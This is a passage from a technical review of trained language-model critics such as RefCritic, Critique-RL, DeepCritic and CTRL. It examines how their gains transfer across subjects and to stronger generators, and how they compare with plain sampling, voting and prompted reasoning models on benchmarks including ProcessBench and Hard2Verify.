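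A small gain on TheoremQA doesn't by itself mean that the skill failed to transfer. On two datasets it was trained on, the same critic added 12.7 points on MATH but only 2.4 on AQuA, compared with using no critic. The gain varies at least as much among the training sets as between them and the new ones. The generator also gets fewer than one in five TheoremQA questions right without help, and a critique can't do much if the generator hasn't learned the theorem.

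### From mathematics to code and science

Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic only on mathematics and tested it on LiveCodeBench and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The published table swaps the names of the two RefCritic versions, but in the text the team attributes the larger code gain in the second half of the table to the critic built on the distilled R1 model. The results below are for that critic, with its own base model generating the answers. The last column gives the result of a vote among 16 answers, excluding those the critic rejected.

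| Critic (R1 version) | LiveCodeBench, revised | GPQA, revised | GPQA, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Untrained copy | 52.4 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| SFT | 52.3 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Verdict reward | 53.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 54.1 | 59.3 | 65.1 |

On code, the trained critic gains 3.1 points over no critic, but an untrained copy of the model used as the critic provides 1.4 of them. On GPQA, revision gains only 0.6 points, about one question in a set of 198, while voting gains 3.5 points, about seven questions. The critic's verdicts therefore carried over to science better than its advice did. This may be because rejecting an answer requires less subject knowledge than explaining how to fix it. The critic may also answer the question itself and compare the two answers, which the verdict reward encourages and which would work in any subject the base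 model knows.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that RefCritic's gains are smaller on code and science than in mathematics, but how much smaller depends on the version. Compared with an untrained copy, the Qwen version gained 6.7 to 9.9 points on the three mathematics sets, 2.0 on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on GPQA. The R1 version gained 6.3 points on AIME 2025 but only 1.5 on OlympiadBench, about the same as its gains on code (1.7) and science (1.6). It's hard to see a loss from changing subject in the R1 results, although differences this small are close to the noise.

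The Qwen version's half-point gain on GPQA is also hard to interpret because its generator scores 19.5% without a critic, below the 25% that blind guessing among the four options would get. Either the team asked the questions without the options, or many answers failed because of their format, which a critic can't be expected to fix.

### Verdicts when most answers are wrong

Xi and colleagues also report verdict accuracy on TheoremQA for the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two generators that their 7B critics had not trained with. The last two rows below are the scores of a critic that always gives the same verdict, which follow from the generators' accuracy.

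| Critic | R1 generator: verdicts right | R1 generator: revised accuracy | 72B generator: verdicts right | 72B generator: revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.6 | – | 21.4 |
| SFT | 24.4 | 29.8 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| CTRL | 21.3 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Critique-RL | 51.1 | 30.4 | 46.6 | 23.5 |
| Always "correct" | 21.6 | – | 21.4 | – |
| Always "incorrect" | 78.4 | – | 78.6 | – |

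Critique-RL's 51.1% accuracy is 27 points below what a critic would get by rejecting everything, and the other critics score almost exactly what a critic would get by approving everything. Xi and colleagues describe Critique-RL's accuracy as double that of the other critics and take it as a sign of strong generalization.

Part of this drop in verdict accuracy comes from a change in the share of answers that are right. On 500 MATH problems with the same R1 generator, 84.6% of the answers are right, and the Critique-RL critic's verdicts are right 93.0% of the time. If the critic accepts every right answer on both sets, it catches 55% of the wrong answers on MATH and 38% on TheoremQA, a smaller decline than the fall in verdict accuracy from 93.0% to 51.1% suggests. The verdict reward may have taught the critic to lean towards approval, since the 7B generator's average accuracy on the three training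 sets was about 62%.

The choice of baseline also matters when comparing revised accuracies. With the R1 generator, every critic raised accuracy by at least 7 points, including those that approved nearly everything. Those critics can have given the generator little reason to change its answers, so most of that gain must come from the second attempt itself. Critique-RL improved on the SFT critic by 0.6 points (five questions) with the R1 generator and by 1.9 points (15 questions) with the 72B generator.

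### From code to everything else

Xie and colleagues tested their CTRL critic, which was trained on code, on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The critic wrote several critiques of each answer, and the researchers chose the answer that more critiques called correct.

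The critic picked the better answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 350 pairs, the margin of error is about five points. Xie and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and say the critic was more accurate than those models on the coding pairs.

This is a demanding test because the subjects, the source of the answers and the task all differ from training. However, an overall score of 64.3% can't establish transfer unless it is compared with the critic's score before training. CTRL started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already knew some mathematics and general facts. If training had improved the critic mainly on code, we would expect a strong result on coding and an ordinary one elsewhere.

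The kinds of error that a critic learns to find may explain why transfer between fields is only partial. *CritICL* (2026) collects critiques of a small model's typical mistakes and shows them as examples to another model working on a new problem, without training a critic. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 59.7% with critiques from mathematics, 58.4% with critiques from GPQA and 59.5% with a mixture. The paper's explanation is that some errors occur in every field, such as a missed constraint or a skipped step, while others belong to one field, such as a misapplied formula. A critic trained on mathematics could therefore keep only part of its skill in physics.

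Writing out an analysis may also help a model handle unfamiliar material. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two models that predict how well a solution is going, a different task from explaining an error. One writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, and the other outputs a number directly. The model that writes out its reasoning generalized markedly better to GPQA and to mathematics problems both easier and harder than the training data. DeepCritic's long critiques fit this pattern, although no experiment isolates the effect of critique length on its olympiad results.

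### Stronger generators

If a small critic can help a large generator, people might use models they understand well to check ones they don't. The largest gain of this kind in mathematics came from DeepCritic's 7B critic, which raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 77.0% to 82.0%. The untrained 7B critic lowered it to 76.2%, so the generator got 29 more problems right with the trained critic than with the untrained one. On 60 AIME problems, the generator got 7 right without a critic, 9 with the trained critic and 8 with the untrained one, but these differences are too small to be meaningful.

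With the critiques, the 72B generator repaired 30% of its wrong MATH solutions (7.0% of all problems, out of the 23.0% it had got wrong), compared with 18% for the 7B generator. This is some evidence that the gain doesn't come mostly from leaked answers, because the problems a 72B model gets wrong are harder, and a 7B critic is less likely to solve them. But a larger model may also be better at recognizing a correct answer in a critique.

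Critique-RL's 7B critic helped the same 72B model less, raising its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, although 89.2% of the critic's verdicts were correct. Xi and colleagues had trained their usual generator to follow critiques, but the 72B model probably had no such training. The two teams also used different prompts, and Yang and colleagues' generator revised only the solutions that the critic had rejected. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gain.

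CTRL's results with a model it was not trained on depend on the test set. Xie and colleagues trained the critic on revisions by the Qwen coder and then paired it with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of programs that pass all their tests.

| Critic of GPT-4o's programs | Rounds | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen coder | 1 | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
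| GPT-4o itself | 1 | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| CTRL | 1 | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |
| Untrained Qwen coder | 5 | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 |
| GPT-4o itself | 5 | 20.61 | 35.18 | 76.61 |
| CTRL | 5 | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

On CodeContests, the trained critic gained 4.8 points over five rounds, although its training covered only one round. The untrained critic lost 1.1 points, mainly because it led GPT-4o to break about twice as many correct programs (6.30% of all programs against 3.03%). But on LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic beat the trained one by 2.0 points after one round and by 1.4 after five. GPT-4o also did better as its own critic than with CTRL.

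CodeContests is probably the closest of the three test sets to CTRL's training data, which came from competition sites such as Codeforces. The team removed 47 training problems that also appeared in the test sets, so the critic hadn't seen the same problems, but it had seen many of the same type. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with about 112 problems with five samples each, so a two-point gap is roughly two problems, which is too few to show that training made the critic worse for GPT-4o. Still, two of the three sets show no clear benefit over a critic without the training, which is reason to doubt the general claim that the trained critic helps stronger generators.

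A critic trained with a revision reward may transfer poorly to a new generator, because the reward depends on how well the generator revises. If the generator repairs 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 30% of right ones, the critic should object only when it thinks a draft is more than 60% likely to be wrong. With a stronger generator that repairs 40% and spoils 10%, the threshold falls to 20%. A critic that had learned the first threshold would stay silent on drafts with a 20% to 60% chance of being wrong, even though objecting would help the second generator. A localization reward avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a generator. Yang and colleagues trained their critic on human labels, without involving the two generators they used for revision.

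The evidence for this difference is limited, since DeepCritic and CTRL work in different fields. Gandhi and colleagues' critics, which learned from judgements of critique quality rather than from revisions, did help six larger coding agents. However, *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports good transfer from Caddie, a critic that learned from the results of a single small model, Qwen3-4B. Caddie gives feedback to a model answering questions from MuSiQue, a dataset where each answer requires combining several facts.

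The paper then pairs Caddie with three other generators, without further training. When the relevant passages came with the question, success rates rose by 9.3 to 13.2 points over no critic. When the generators had to search Wikipedia for the passages, the gains were 0.8 to 6.2 points. The smallest took Qwen3.8-27B from 26.69% to 27.50%. In all six conditions, average success rates were higher with Caddie than with either of two untrained critics, Qwen3-4B and the much stronger Kimi K3. This is better evidence than the CTRL result, because it covers several generators and compares the trained critic with a strong untrained one. The questions still came from the set the critic had trained on, so only the generator was new.

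RefCritic's test with stronger generators uses only the critic's verdicts, not its advice. Tang and colleagues used the 14B critic to filter answers to AIME 2025 problems from QwQ, a 32B reasoning model. With 32 answers per problem, filtering raised majority-vote accuracy by 1.5 points over ordinary voting and by 1.1 over letting QwQ filter its own answers. On 30 problems, each gain is less than half a problem. They report similar results with a distilled 32B model and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This consistency makes a small benefit more plausible, but all three tests use the same 30 problems.

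### From critiquing to solving

The last kind of transfer concerns the critic's own ability to solve problems. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether learning to critique programs makes a model better at writing them. It trains two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of two tasks. In the ordinary task, the model writes a program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. In the critique task, the model reads a problem and another model's program, judges whether the program is correct, and receives a reward based on that verdict. No generator reads the critique.

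Ruan and colleagues replaced different shares of the ordinary task's data with data for the critique task, keeping the total amount the same. The table gives the 4B model's scores for writing programs. The average covers five measures, including the two listed separately.

| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 54.2 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary task only | 45.7 | 56.6 | 23.0 |
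| 20% critique task | 47.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| 50% critique task | 46.2 | 56.0 | 22.3 |
| Critique task only | 44.5 | 56.6 | 17.6 |

Training a model only on critiques made it slightly worse on average at writing programs, and much worse on BigCodeBench-Hard. Ruan and colleagues suggest that such a model drifts towards judging programs when it should be writing them.

Mixed training with a 20% share did better than training on the ordinary task alone, by an average of 1.5 points for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 8B model. One problem is that the team used LiveCodeBench scores both to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep and to report results. Without LiveCodeBench, the gain is 1.2 points for the 4B model and 1.9 for the 8B model, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain it. Both models improved, and mixed training scored at least as well as ordinary training on every measure, which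 makes the gain more believable than a single difference of 1.5 points would be.

Mixed training also helped outside programming. On four of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems, the 4B model averaged 46.7% before training, 48.8% after ordinary training and 52.8% after mixed training. The four tasks included logic puzzles and date arithmetic, and the model scored highest on each after mixed training. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gain to critical thinking that carries over to new tasks. But mixed training is also more varied, and any second task might have had the same effect. Replacing 20% of the data with another exercise, such as predicting a program's output, would help to separate the two explanations.

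The trained 4B model also did no better on LiveCodeBench when the team used its critiques to choose among its own programs. For each problem, the model wrote 10 programs and critiqued each one 64 times, and the team kept the program with the most favourable verdicts. Ruan and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models can't reliably judge their own finished answers without the reasoning behind them or some outside signal.

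The training labels may be another reason. To avoid penalizing correct programs that ran out of time, the team labeled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that failed 5 of 30 tests therefore counted as correct, and a critique that found the bug received no reward. LiveCodeBench accepts only programs that pass every test, so choosing well among ten attempts often requires telling a nearly correct program from a fully correct one. The verdict reward had trained the model to treat the two as the same.

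## Does a trained critic beat more samples or a general reasoning model asked to check?

Comparing a trained critic with an untrained copy of itself measures what the training added. Someone who just wants correct answers could instead ask a general reasoning model, which already works through problems at length, to check the solution, or skip the checking and spend the same compute on more attempts at the problem.

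### Two rankings of the same two models

Yang and colleagues compared DeepCritic with a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had no critic training. Across the four parts of ProcessBench, DeepCritic averaged an F1 of 66.3 and the distilled model 61.3. DeepCritic correctly located the error in more of the faulty solutions (56% against 48%), while the distilled model accepted more of the sound ones (85% against 81%). When Tang and colleagues later ran both models for the RefCritic paper, the distilled model had the higher average F1, as the table shows.

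| Model | Yang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, 7B | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 61.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.4 | 60.2 |

DeepCritic's score hardly changed. The two general models gained 6 to 8 points, and the R1 distillation gained most on the hardest part, Omni-MATH, rising from 46.8 to 56.9. So the disagreement is about how well the general models do, and three differences in procedure could explain it.

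Tang and colleagues used the original ProcessBench prompt, which asks for the number of the earliest faulty paragraph. Yang and colleagues found that this prompt tends to make models answer without reasoning first, so they rewrote it to ask for a critique of every step up to the first error. A reasoning model thinks before it answers under either prompt, so it has little to gain from the rewrite and may do worse if the required format interferes.

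The two teams also extracted the step numbers differently. Yang and colleagues asked each model to put the number in a box at the end. Tang and colleagues had a Qwen model identify the step from each critique, so a critique that describes the right error can be marked correct even if it gives the wrong number or none. DeepCritic had learned to end with a step number, so it had less to gain from this method.

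Both teams sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Their settings differed only in top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a set value. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.9, and Tang and colleagues to 0.95. It would be surprising if such a small difference changed one model's score by six points and the other's by less than one.

GPT-4o's scores hint that the prompt explains the difference. It averages 58.3 with the rewritten prompt but scored 61.9 in Zheng and colleagues' original test, which didn't use the Qwen model to extract answers. However, the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Neither team reports testing both 7B models with both prompts and both ways of extracting the answer, which would settle the question. Until someone does, it's fair to say that the two 7B models are close and that which one scores higher depends on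 the test procedure.

Extra sampling also narrows the gap in Yang and colleagues' own results. They had each model write eight critiques of a solution and took the most common judgement. DeepCritic's average on ProcessBench rose from 66.3 to 69.9, and the R1 distillation's rose from 61.3 to 68.6, which cut DeepCritic's lead from 5.0 points to 1.3. With eight critiques, the R1 distillation, a general reasoning model, also scored higher than DeepCritic did with one.

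### Critic training on top of reasoning training

RefCritic's results separate the two kinds of training better, because Tang and colleagues trained one critic from an instruction-following model and one from an R1 distillation. These are average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Starting model (14B) | Prompted to check | After RefCritic training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.7 | 68.0 |
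| R1 distillation | 68.8 | 77.1 |

Distillation from a reasoning model improves the instruction-following model by 19.1 points, and RefCritic's critic training improves it by 18.3. Both together add 27.4 points, much less than the sum, so the model seems to learn partly the same thing from each. That isn't surprising, because RefCritic's example critiques came from a larger R1 distillation. The prompted 7B distillation also comes within half a point of the Qwen critic (67.5), which is twice its size.

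The length of the critiques fits this reading. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic writes about 3,500 tokens, close to the 3,000 that the R1 critic wrote before reinforcement learning, and it scores about as well as the prompted R1 distillation. With only two models this could be a coincidence, but much of what the Qwen critic learned may have been to think for longer before giving a verdict.

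RefCritic's 8.3-point gain over the R1 distillation is therefore the better evidence for training critics. It is larger than the six-point difference that a change of procedure made for the 7B distillation, and it holds on every part of ProcessBench, from 5.8 points on MATH to 10.4 on GSM8K. All the models in this comparison also went through the same extraction step.

This critic's output also grew, to 8,000 tokens. Voting over three 3,000-token critiques from an untrained model would use about the same compute. In Yang and colleagues' test, voting over eight critiques raised the 7B distillation's score by 7.3 points. Tang and colleagues don't report a ProcessBench score for the 14B distillation with voting. Voting might recover most of the 8.3 points, but it can also help a trained critic, and it raised DeepCritic's score by 3.6 points.

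ThinkPRM (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that critic training doesn't automatically improve on prompting. It uses supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, to make a reasoning model better at checking steps. In Tang and colleagues' run, the 14B version averages 63.3, below the prompted R1 distillations of 14B (68.8) and 7B (67.5). ThinkPRM may have scored lower because it was given a prompt it wasn't trained on, as may have happened to the R1 distillation in the DeepCritic comparison. One run by another team isn't enough to conclude that the fine-tuning did harm.

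### Harder solutions and newer models

Most ProcessBench solutions come from open models of 2024, and few of its problems ask for a proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests checkers on stronger work, using solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps of the 200 solutions that the team kept. About 78% of the problems are open-ended, against 10% in ProcessBench, so a checker can rarely rely on comparing final answers. A step also counts as wrong if it relies on a result without stating and applying it properly.

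One of the three tasks is to name the first faulty step, scored in the same way as the ProcessBench F1:

| Model | F1 for the first error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 16.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model trained specifically to score steps, had the best ProcessBench score in Pandit and colleagues' comparison, 78.3, but scored 37.3 here. The general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, fell about as far, from 60.2 in Tang and colleagues' run to 16.4, so the drop isn't good evidence that specialist training fails to carry over to harder work. The specialist still scores more than twice as high as the general model. But it trails newer reasoning models, and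 Qwen3-30B-A3B beats it by 13 points with less than half the parameters.

Weak checkers mostly fail by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an F1 of 2.5 on this task, although its accuracies on sound and faulty solutions average 49.4. These figures imply that it accepts about 98% of the sound solutions and locates the error in only about 1% of the faulty ones.

None of the 29 models in the test is a critic trained with the rewards described in the earlier sections. DeepCritic and RefCritic both started from Qwen2.5-generation models or distillations onto them, and the untrained Qwen models score below 20 on this test. RefCritic scores about the same on ProcessBench as the process reward model (77.1 versus 78.3), which gives little reason to assume it would do better on olympiad proofs, though it might, because it writes out an analysis while the reward model only outputs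 numbers. With 200 solutions, a gap of a few points between two models in this table is weak evidence that one is better.

Even GPT-5, the best checker in the test, dates from 2025. Comparisons with models from 2026 are scarcer, and they tend to favour specialist critics in their own domains. Rahman and colleagues' agent critic and the proof critic in *AdvancedMathBench* both outscored GPT-5.5 in tests run by their own teams. But on proofs from Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues' untrained validator did as well as their trained one, so a better way of using a general model made critic training unnecessary there.

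### Three times as many samples

Critique-RL's loop uses three generations for each answer, one for the solution, one for the critique and one for the revision. Xi and colleagues therefore compared K runs of the loop with 3K separate solutions, taking the most common answer in both cases. The separate solutions came from a 7B model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems directly, on the same worked solutions as Critique-RL's generator. These are the accuracies on MATH:

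| K | Direct model, K samples | Direct model, 2K samples | Direct model, 3K samples | Critique-RL, K loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 65.9 |

With the same number of generations (the last two columns), the loop leads by 4 to 9 points, and a single loop of three generations beats a vote of twelve solutions, 58.4 to 56.8. The critic contributes more than these leads suggest, because the generator inside the loop had no reinforcement learning and solves only 45.7% of the problems on its own.

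However, reinforcement learning had raised the direct model only four points above that generator, so it was a weak baseline. Xi and colleagues also trained a model with SCoRe, a method that teaches one model to correct its own first attempt. It scored 56.5% on its second attempt, using two generations and no separate critic. Critique-RL beats SCoRe by 1.9 points, not much more than the one-point differences that tiny changes in settings caused in the same team's tests. Much of Critique-RL's advantage over plain sampling may come from training a model to revise. The team doesn't report how SCoRe does with voting over several runs.

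More revisions don't make up for a poor critique. Xi and colleagues sampled up to 64 revisions of each draft and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. On GSM8K, one revision using feedback from the 7B Critique-RL critic solved more problems than 64 revisions using feedback from the SFT critic. If the SFT critic wrongly approves a draft, its feedback doesn't prompt the generator to fix it, however many revisions are sampled.

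### Filtering a vote

A critic can also improve a vote by discarding solutions before the count. Suppose a generator writes 64 solutions, of which 12 have the right answer, 20 share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Plain voting picks the shared wrong answer, and would probably do so with 256 solutions too, because the proportions would stay about the same. A critic that wrongly rejects 20% of the correct solutions and rightly rejects 60% of the wrong ones leaves about 10 correct solutions and 8 with the shared wrong answer, so the right answer wins. This fails if the critic makes the same mistake as the generator, which is a real risk when both started as the same model.

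Yang and colleagues found that filtering solutions with the untrained Qwen critic could make the vote worse, while DeepCritic improved it in most settings, usually by more than the other critics. Tang and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison at equal compute. Each pair below gives the accuracy of a plain vote, then the accuracy after RefCritic filters the solutions. The larger vote uses 64 solutions on AIME and 16 on OlympiadBench.

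| Generator | Test set | 8 solutions | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | AIME 2025 | 19.2 / 21.5 | 23.3 / 24.4 |
| Qwen, 14B | AIME 2024 | 16.5 / 21.4 | 16.6 / 26.6 |
| Qwen, 14B | OlympiadBench | 52.2 / 57.3 | 53.6 / 59.2 |
| R1 distillation, 14B | AIME 2025 | 61.6 / 65.2 | 62.0 / 68.1 |
| R1 distillation, 14B | AIME 2024 | 78.7 / 80.4 | 80.1 / 82.5 |
| R1 distillation, 14B | OlympiadBench | 82.7 / 83.9 | 83.3 / 84.7 |

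Eight solutions and eight critiques take 16 generations, so the fair comparison on OlympiadBench is a plain vote over 16 solutions. The critic scores 3.7 points higher than that vote with the Qwen generator and 0.6 higher with the R1 generator. On AIME, eight filtered solutions beat a plain vote over 64 in three of the four cases, with a quarter of the generations. In those three cases, plain voting had almost stopped improving by 64 solutions, which is when a critic can help most.

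Comparing methods by number of generations favors the Qwen critic, because its critiques are long. If Qwen's solutions average 700 tokens (an assumed figure, since the paper doesn't give one), eight solutions and eight critiques of 3,500 tokens come to 33,600 tokens, enough for 48 plain solutions. On AIME 2024 the critic would still win, because even 64 plain solutions reach only 16.6%. It would probably lose on AIME 2025, and the result on OlympiadBench is unclear without a vote over more plain solutions. Counting tokens instead of generations matters less for the R1 distillation, whose solutions are likely to be long as well.

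The gain from filtering solutions doesn't always come from critic training. On AIME 2024, the R1 distillation scored 82.4% when it filtered its own 64 solutions without critic training, compared with 82.5% when RefCritic did the filtering. On AIME 2025, RefCritic led 68.1% to 62.9%, a difference of about one and a half problems out of 30.

A critic can also use extra compute. Tang and colleagues sampled up to 64 critiques per solution and combined them, which improved RefCritic's judgements by up to 4% on AIME 2025 and much less on OlympiadBench. Whether to use extra compute for more solutions or more critiques therefore depends on the problem set, and neither paper identifies the best split.

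### Resampling an agent's run

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques with plain resampling for agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run simulated experiments or search for answers. Its method, ECHO, trains the critic and the generator together. The generator attempts a task once and receives the official score. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The generator then retries the task once with each critique, and GRPO updates both models.

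If the first attempt scores s₀ and the retry scores s₁, the critic's reward is

ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)).

The formula is meant to give more credit for improvements near the maximum score of 1. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Under GRPO the first score cancels out, as it does in Critique-RL's improvement reward, so the formula only widens the differences between high scores among the eight retries. It has no effect on tasks with a pass-or-fail score, so the team tested it only on the shopping and experiment tasks, where removing it lowered the 4B agent's scores by 3.3 and 4.3 points respectively.

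To check that the critiques helped beyond giving the model another try, the team compared critic-guided retries with fresh attempts made without a critique. Late in training on the shopping tasks, eight guided retries scored on average 7.54 points higher than the first attempt, while eight unguided ones scored on average 0.23 points higher. On the experiment tasks, the gains were 3.78 and 0.34 points.

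This is good evidence that the critiques carry useful information, but it doesn't show that they work better than more attempts. Eight fresh attempts should average the same as the first, apart from chance, because the same model makes them all. The benefit of resampling comes from choosing among the attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time, eight independent attempts still average 50%, but there is a 99.6% chance that at least one succeeds. The critic saw the official score, so a fair comparison would also let resampling use that score to keep the best attempt. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

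They also argue that a critic goes stale if the generator improves and the critic doesn't. The most common errors changed during training, and the critiques changed with them. By Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels, the share of critiques on the shopping tasks that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Across the four kinds of task, the 4B agent averaged 69.5 with a frozen critic, 77.9 with full ECHO, and 70.6 with ordinary GRPO and no critic.

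The frozen critic therefore gave no benefit on average. But it seems to have been untrained, since the critic starts as the same base model as the agent and the paper describes no critic training before the joint loop. The drop could come from that missing training as easily as from the critic going stale as the agent changed. Freezing a critic halfway through joint training would separate the two explanations. The distinction matters for CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic, whose critics all learned from a fixed generator.

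ECHO scored 7.3 points higher than ordinary GRPO but took 11% to 25% more training time, depending on the task. The 7B agent gained 4.9 points. Neither result shows how well GRPO would have done with the extra time, although it would have improved little if its training curve had already levelled off.
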